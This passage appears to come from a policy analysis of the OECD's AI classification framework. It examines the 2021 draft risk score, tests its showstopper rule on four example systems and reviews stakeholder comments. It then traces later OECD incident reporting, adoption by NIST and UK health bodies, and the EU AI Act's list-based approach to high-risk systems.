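EPIC considered an estimate of 15 to 20 minutes for an assessment unrealistic, because a proper one would probably involve several parties. CSET's workers took just under 11 minutes on average, but they were judging short descriptions and didn't have to gather any information.

Digital Health CRC's *DHCRC localisation of OECD AI Classification Framework* describes a later project that adapted the questions to Australian healthcare. Between November 2024 and September 2025, the project developed a prototype web tool with questions and guidance specific to that sector. Users tried it and gave feedback in focus groups. The survey results suggest that narrower questions could improve agreement, but focus groups can't establish that. Several people would need to classify the same hospital system independently to test it.

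## From a trial risk score to later rules and tools

In the last part of its 2021 consultation draft, the OECD proposed a trial method for turning a completed checklist into a basic risk assessment "without requiring additional input". Inconsistent answers matter more under this method because it adds them up.

The method separated only the lowest risk level from everything above it. The OECD thought this was the most important distinction in practice, because it shows whether a system poses any non-trivial ethical or societal risk. Systems above the lowest level would need a deeper analysis, which the OECD did not attempt.

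### How the score worked

Some answers were "showstoppers", any one of which ruled out the lowest risk level. The OECD's example was a system that can cause immediate physical harm. Most other answers counted towards a total score. An effect on workers tended to raise the total, and using anonymised data instead of identified data tended to lower it. Policymakers would then choose the highest total that still counted as lowest risk and decide whether to give some answers more weight than others.

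The OECD's table has ten showstoppers. One is performing a critical function, two are risks to health and housing, and seven are risks to rights: life and physical and mental integrity, liberty and security, fair trial and effective remedy, freedom of thought, freedom of expression, education, and free elections. All ten come from the draft's Context dimension, so an assessor can check for them without understanding the system's data or model. This is a strength because many people left technical questions blank in the survey.

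The choice of rights is harder to defend. Discrimination and privacy are not showstoppers, although the OECD names bias as a typical risk of AI. If a hiring tool unfairly rejected women, that alone would not raise it above the lowest level.

The running total had more serious problems. For many answers, the assessor had to judge from the system's use whether they raised or lowered the risk, so the total depended on more than the answers themselves. These answers included the industry, the business function, low autonomy and five of the seven tasks, including forecasting, the main task of a credit-scoring system. The table also has rows for a model's transparency, robustness and reproducibility, but the worked examples in the same draft have no answers for any of these.

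Adding up the answers creates further problems. With equal weights, anonymising the data could cancel out an effect on workers, even though anonymity doesn't help someone who loses a job. Some facts could also be counted twice. A credit-scoring system would get one entry for using personal data and another because those data identify people, and technical maturity appears twice in the table. The OECD acknowledged that the criteria might depend on each other and deferred the question of how to combine them.

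### The four examples under the showstopper rule

The OECD did not apply the method to its own examples, but the draft contains the answers needed to check them for showstoppers.

| System | Answers in the draft that match a showstopper | Lowest risk level possible if only direct and immediate risks to rights and well-being count? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Critical function; fair trial and remedy; education; housing | No |
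| AlphaGo Zero | None | Yes |
| Qlector LEAP | Life and integrity; health | Unclear |
| GPT-3 for creative writing | Fair trial and remedy; freedom of thought; free elections | Probably |

AlphaGo Zero passes despite its high autonomy, which is the sensible result. CSET had already reached the same conclusion in a post on the OECD's site, writing that a classification could flag AlphaGo Zero as not needing much regulation, unlike a missile defence system with high autonomy and high impact. Autonomy could still count against the program in the running total, but policymakers could set the limit high enough for AlphaGo Zero to pass.

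The result for GPT-3 depends on how strictly one reads the table. For rights and well-being, the OECD counted only negative effects and only "direct and immediate" risks. The checklist's "outcome-dependent" ticks don't show whether an effect meets either condition. A writing tool could influence an election, but only if someone publishes the text and voters believe it, so the tool passes on a strict reading. If any possible effect counts, a tool for writing stories fails along with credit scoring.

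Qlector LEAP is harder to judge because a production schedule might endanger workers fairly directly, while a sales forecast would not. The tick for physical integrity doesn't settle the question, because the checklist for the examples combines physical integrity with human dignity in a single row. The risk table lists the two separately, and only physical integrity is a showstopper.

Credit scoring fails even on the strict reading, because the row for critical functions has no "direct and immediate" condition. But CSET's experts had decided that credit scoring was not a critical function. If it isn't one, the result would depend on questions such as whether refusing someone a mortgage is a direct and immediate risk to their housing. So the outcome for the example with the clearest effect on people's lives could depend on the disputed question of whether credit scoring is a critical function.

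### What the OECD removed and what it promised

The OECD dropped the table and both mechanisms from the 2022 report. It also withdrew the claim that the checklist was enough, and wrote instead that the answers could be useful for assessing risk if "augmented by information on governance and risk mitigation processes". The OECD does not explain the change in the report's chapter on next steps.

The OECD kept the draft's typical criteria for a risk level: the harm, the system's reach and how much choice people have. It also promised that the next phase of work would produce an "actionable AI system risk methodology" based on the framework. The expert group planned to take systems in clearly different risk categories and examine which criteria helped tell them apart. It would then calibrate the criteria, where possible, with evidence from a planned Global AI Incidents Tracker.

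This plan addressed a basic weakness of the trial score, which had no evidence behind its choice of showstoppers. With enough recorded incidents, the group could have checked whether, for example, systems that people can't opt out of cause more harm than others. But incident records also have gaps. A person whom a bank wrongly refuses may never learn that an algorithm was involved, so the refusal may never be recorded as an incident.

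### What commenters wanted on risk

Several organisations that commented on the draft wanted the OECD to say more about risk. Canada's government already had a risk-assessment tool, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which Deshaies compared with the OECD framework. The Canadian tool uses weighted questions about risks and mitigation to calculate an impact level from I to IV. Under a government directive, the level determines which safeguards a department must put in place. The OECD's trial score had no questions about mitigation and no rules that depended on the result.

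Deshaies also suggested replacing "classification" with "characterisation", since the framework describes a system without assigning it to a single category. The OECD kept the title but wrote in the 2022 report that the framework's primary purpose is to "characterise" applications. Deshaies also asked for information on how large an effect is, how long it lasts and how easily someone can reverse it. The OECD added an option for users who can reverse an output, but nothing on size or duration, so the framework doesn't distinguish a bank's refusal that delays a purchase by a week from one that causes a family to lose its home.

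EPIC recommended the Canadian tool as a model because its questions deal more directly with the stakes of a decision, the vulnerability of the people affected and whether the system replaces human judgement. It wanted the OECD to specify who must complete an assessment, at what stage, and which changes require a new one. EPIC also wanted auditors or enforcement bodies to take part in the assessment or review the result, and governments to impose penalties, since companies with high-risk systems might otherwise not spend money on compliance. The OECD did not adopt these proposals.

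In its comments on the draft, the software industry group BSA (2021), whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, supported a risk-based approach and asked for one new criterion, on whether a model is universal, customisable or made for a single customer. The OECD added it, with very similar categories. BSA wanted the criterion to help policymakers divide responsibility between developers and customers, with most of it falling on a customer that commissions its own model. The distinction is useful, but BSA's members sell software to other businesses and would benefit from passing responsibility to them. A customer that retrains a model may also be unable to find flaws in the original training data.

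The Future of Life Institute warned that high-risk systems could easily be classified as low risk. Its members had tested the framework on an imaginary open-source system more intelligent than the average human. Many of the warning signs would be missing because nobody could know in advance who would use the system or whether it would serve a critical function. The institute proposed questions about self-replication, autonomous learning and emotional manipulation. The OECD added a question about whether a model is open-source, but none about replication or manipulation.

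Tolan and colleagues wanted the OECD to rate generality on a simple scale, for example from 1 to 5, and to consider risks to human rights when defining critical functions. The OECD did neither, but it did adopt their warning about using data collected for another purpose. Their example was a tool meant to identify patients whose chronic illness would get worse, but its developers had trained it to predict how much medical care patients would use. At the same risk score, Black patients were more likely than white patients to get worse, so the tool directed preventive care away from them. The trial score had a row for whether the data suit the problem, but an assessor would need to know about the mismatch to fill it in correctly.

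### What the OECD built next

By early December 2026, the promised method had not appeared among the tools on the OECD's AI site. The OECD had instead developed guidance and reporting schemes that cover parts of the task.

The first was the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023), which draws on the classification framework and divides risk management into four steps: defining, assessing, treating and governing risks. An organisation can follow these steps for any system, but they don't give a regulator a way to judge whether one system is riskier than another. The OECD later used them in its due diligence guidance for responsible AI, which explains how companies should find and deal with harms connected to their business. The classification framework therefore influenced that guidance indirectly.

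Work on risk also turned towards comparing other organisations' methods. The plans of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability include mapping existing standards to a common structure, examining certification schemes and building an online tool for comparing frameworks. The group argues that incompatible frameworks make trustworthy AI more costly and harder to enforce. Comparing frameworks is a reasonable priority for an intergovernmental body, but none of the group's five planned steps is a method for scoring AI systems.

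Of the later work, incident reporting follows most closely from the 2022 plan. Members of the classification group, which the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) calls the "former" expert group, discussed definitions between July and October 2022. To design a common reporting form, the OECD studied the classification framework, two collections of AI incidents and its own portal on product recalls. It identified 88 possible criteria and narrowed them to the 29 in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025).

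The reporting framework is active and non-binding, and one of its aims is to help policymakers identify high-risk systems, according to the entry in the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*. The framework could eventually supply the evidence for calibrating a risk score. But incident reports describe systems that have already caused or nearly caused harm, and regulators also need to judge systems with no such record. To estimate how often a type of system goes wrong, they would also have to know how many are in use, which can't be worked out from incident reports alone.

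The OECD now also collects some information on mitigation. Under the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework, organisations that develop advanced AI describe how they manage its risks. In late 2026, the OECD published *Inside AI risk management*, the first in a series on the latest reports. Because these reports come from developers, they can't supply the missing information for a bank that uses a credit-scoring system, where the safeguards depend largely on the bank.

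Calibration may also be unrealistic for the newest systems. In a December 2026 guest post for the OECD, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé argue that the likelihood and severity of many emerging AI risks are hard to estimate with confidence. For example, policymakers may know that AI can help with certain cyber tasks without knowing how many more attacks will follow. They advise policymakers to reduce vulnerabilities and limit the spread of harm. Their objection is weaker for credit scoring, where banks have long records of lending decisions and repayments.

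### Who has used the framework

The best-documented use is in British healthcare, where the regulator MHRA and the assessment body NICE were adapting the checklist. In its launch slides, the OECD described a review that compared 21 frameworks with the nine core areas of health technology assessment. The review found the OECD framework the most complete, and an international panel also rated it highest. The OECD called its framework "pivotal" in developing standards of evidence for evaluating products already on the market.

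The health project also needed more than the checklist provides. The slides list clinical liability, performance in different patient groups, and oversight committees among the topics to cover. This supports the OECD's idea that the framework is a starting point for more detailed lists in a single sector. But the account comes from the OECD and describes work in progress in 2022, so it doesn't show that the finished standards improved any decisions.

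The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made more limited use of the OECD framework. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, adapted the five dimensions for a diagram of the stages of an AI system's life and the people involved in each, but did not adopt the checklist as a way of rating systems. Two NIST officials had belonged to the OECD's expert group, which may have made the borrowing easier.

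Other references are weaker evidence that the framework was used. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, welcomed NIST's acknowledgement, in a draft, of the OECD framework and the EU's planned AI Act. The acknowledgement shows that NIST knew of the framework, but not that anyone classified a system with it.

### The EU's list of uses

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns risk levels without adding up answers. A system is generally high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law can also be high-risk, such as a safety component that needs an outside assessment.

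The EU AI Act lists this use as high-risk, so a bank that scores loan applicants does not have to decide whether credit scoring is a critical function. AlphaGo Zero's use is not on the list. Some ways of managing workers are on it, so parts of a factory system like Qlector LEAP could be high-risk even if its fault detection is not. The Act also distinguishes between a model like GPT-3 and the applications built on it. Developers of general-purpose models have their own duties, and an application can be high-risk because of its purpose. This avoids the OECD's difficulty of classifying a whole model by one use.

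A list is easier to apply than a score, but lawmakers have to anticipate the harmful uses, and companies still argue about what it covers. In 2026 the European Commission consulted on draft guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. BSA noted in its July comments that the guidelines cover both the role of a system's intended purpose and whether it counts as an AI system.

The second of these questions could matter a lot for credit scoring. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe opposed suggestions to exclude systems based on linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical methods. It argued that such systems can still seriously affect people's rights when banks use them to score credit. The OECD's original argument for looking at use as well as technique supports this objection,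 since being wrongly refused credit harms an applicant just as much whether the decision came from a simple formula or a neural network.

Little evidence suggests that the Act's risk levels came from the OECD framework. The Commission proposed its four levels in April 2021, more than a month before the OECD published its consultation draft. The OECD's draft still described an earlier Commission idea with only two levels, low and high, and the OECD added the four levels in its 2022 report. Commission officials belonged to the OECD's expert group, which had been meeting since February 2020, so the two bodies may have influenced each other. But the OECD presented the Act's levels as a separate scheme in its 2022 launch slides, and noted that someone still had to write detailed rules for assigning uses to levels.
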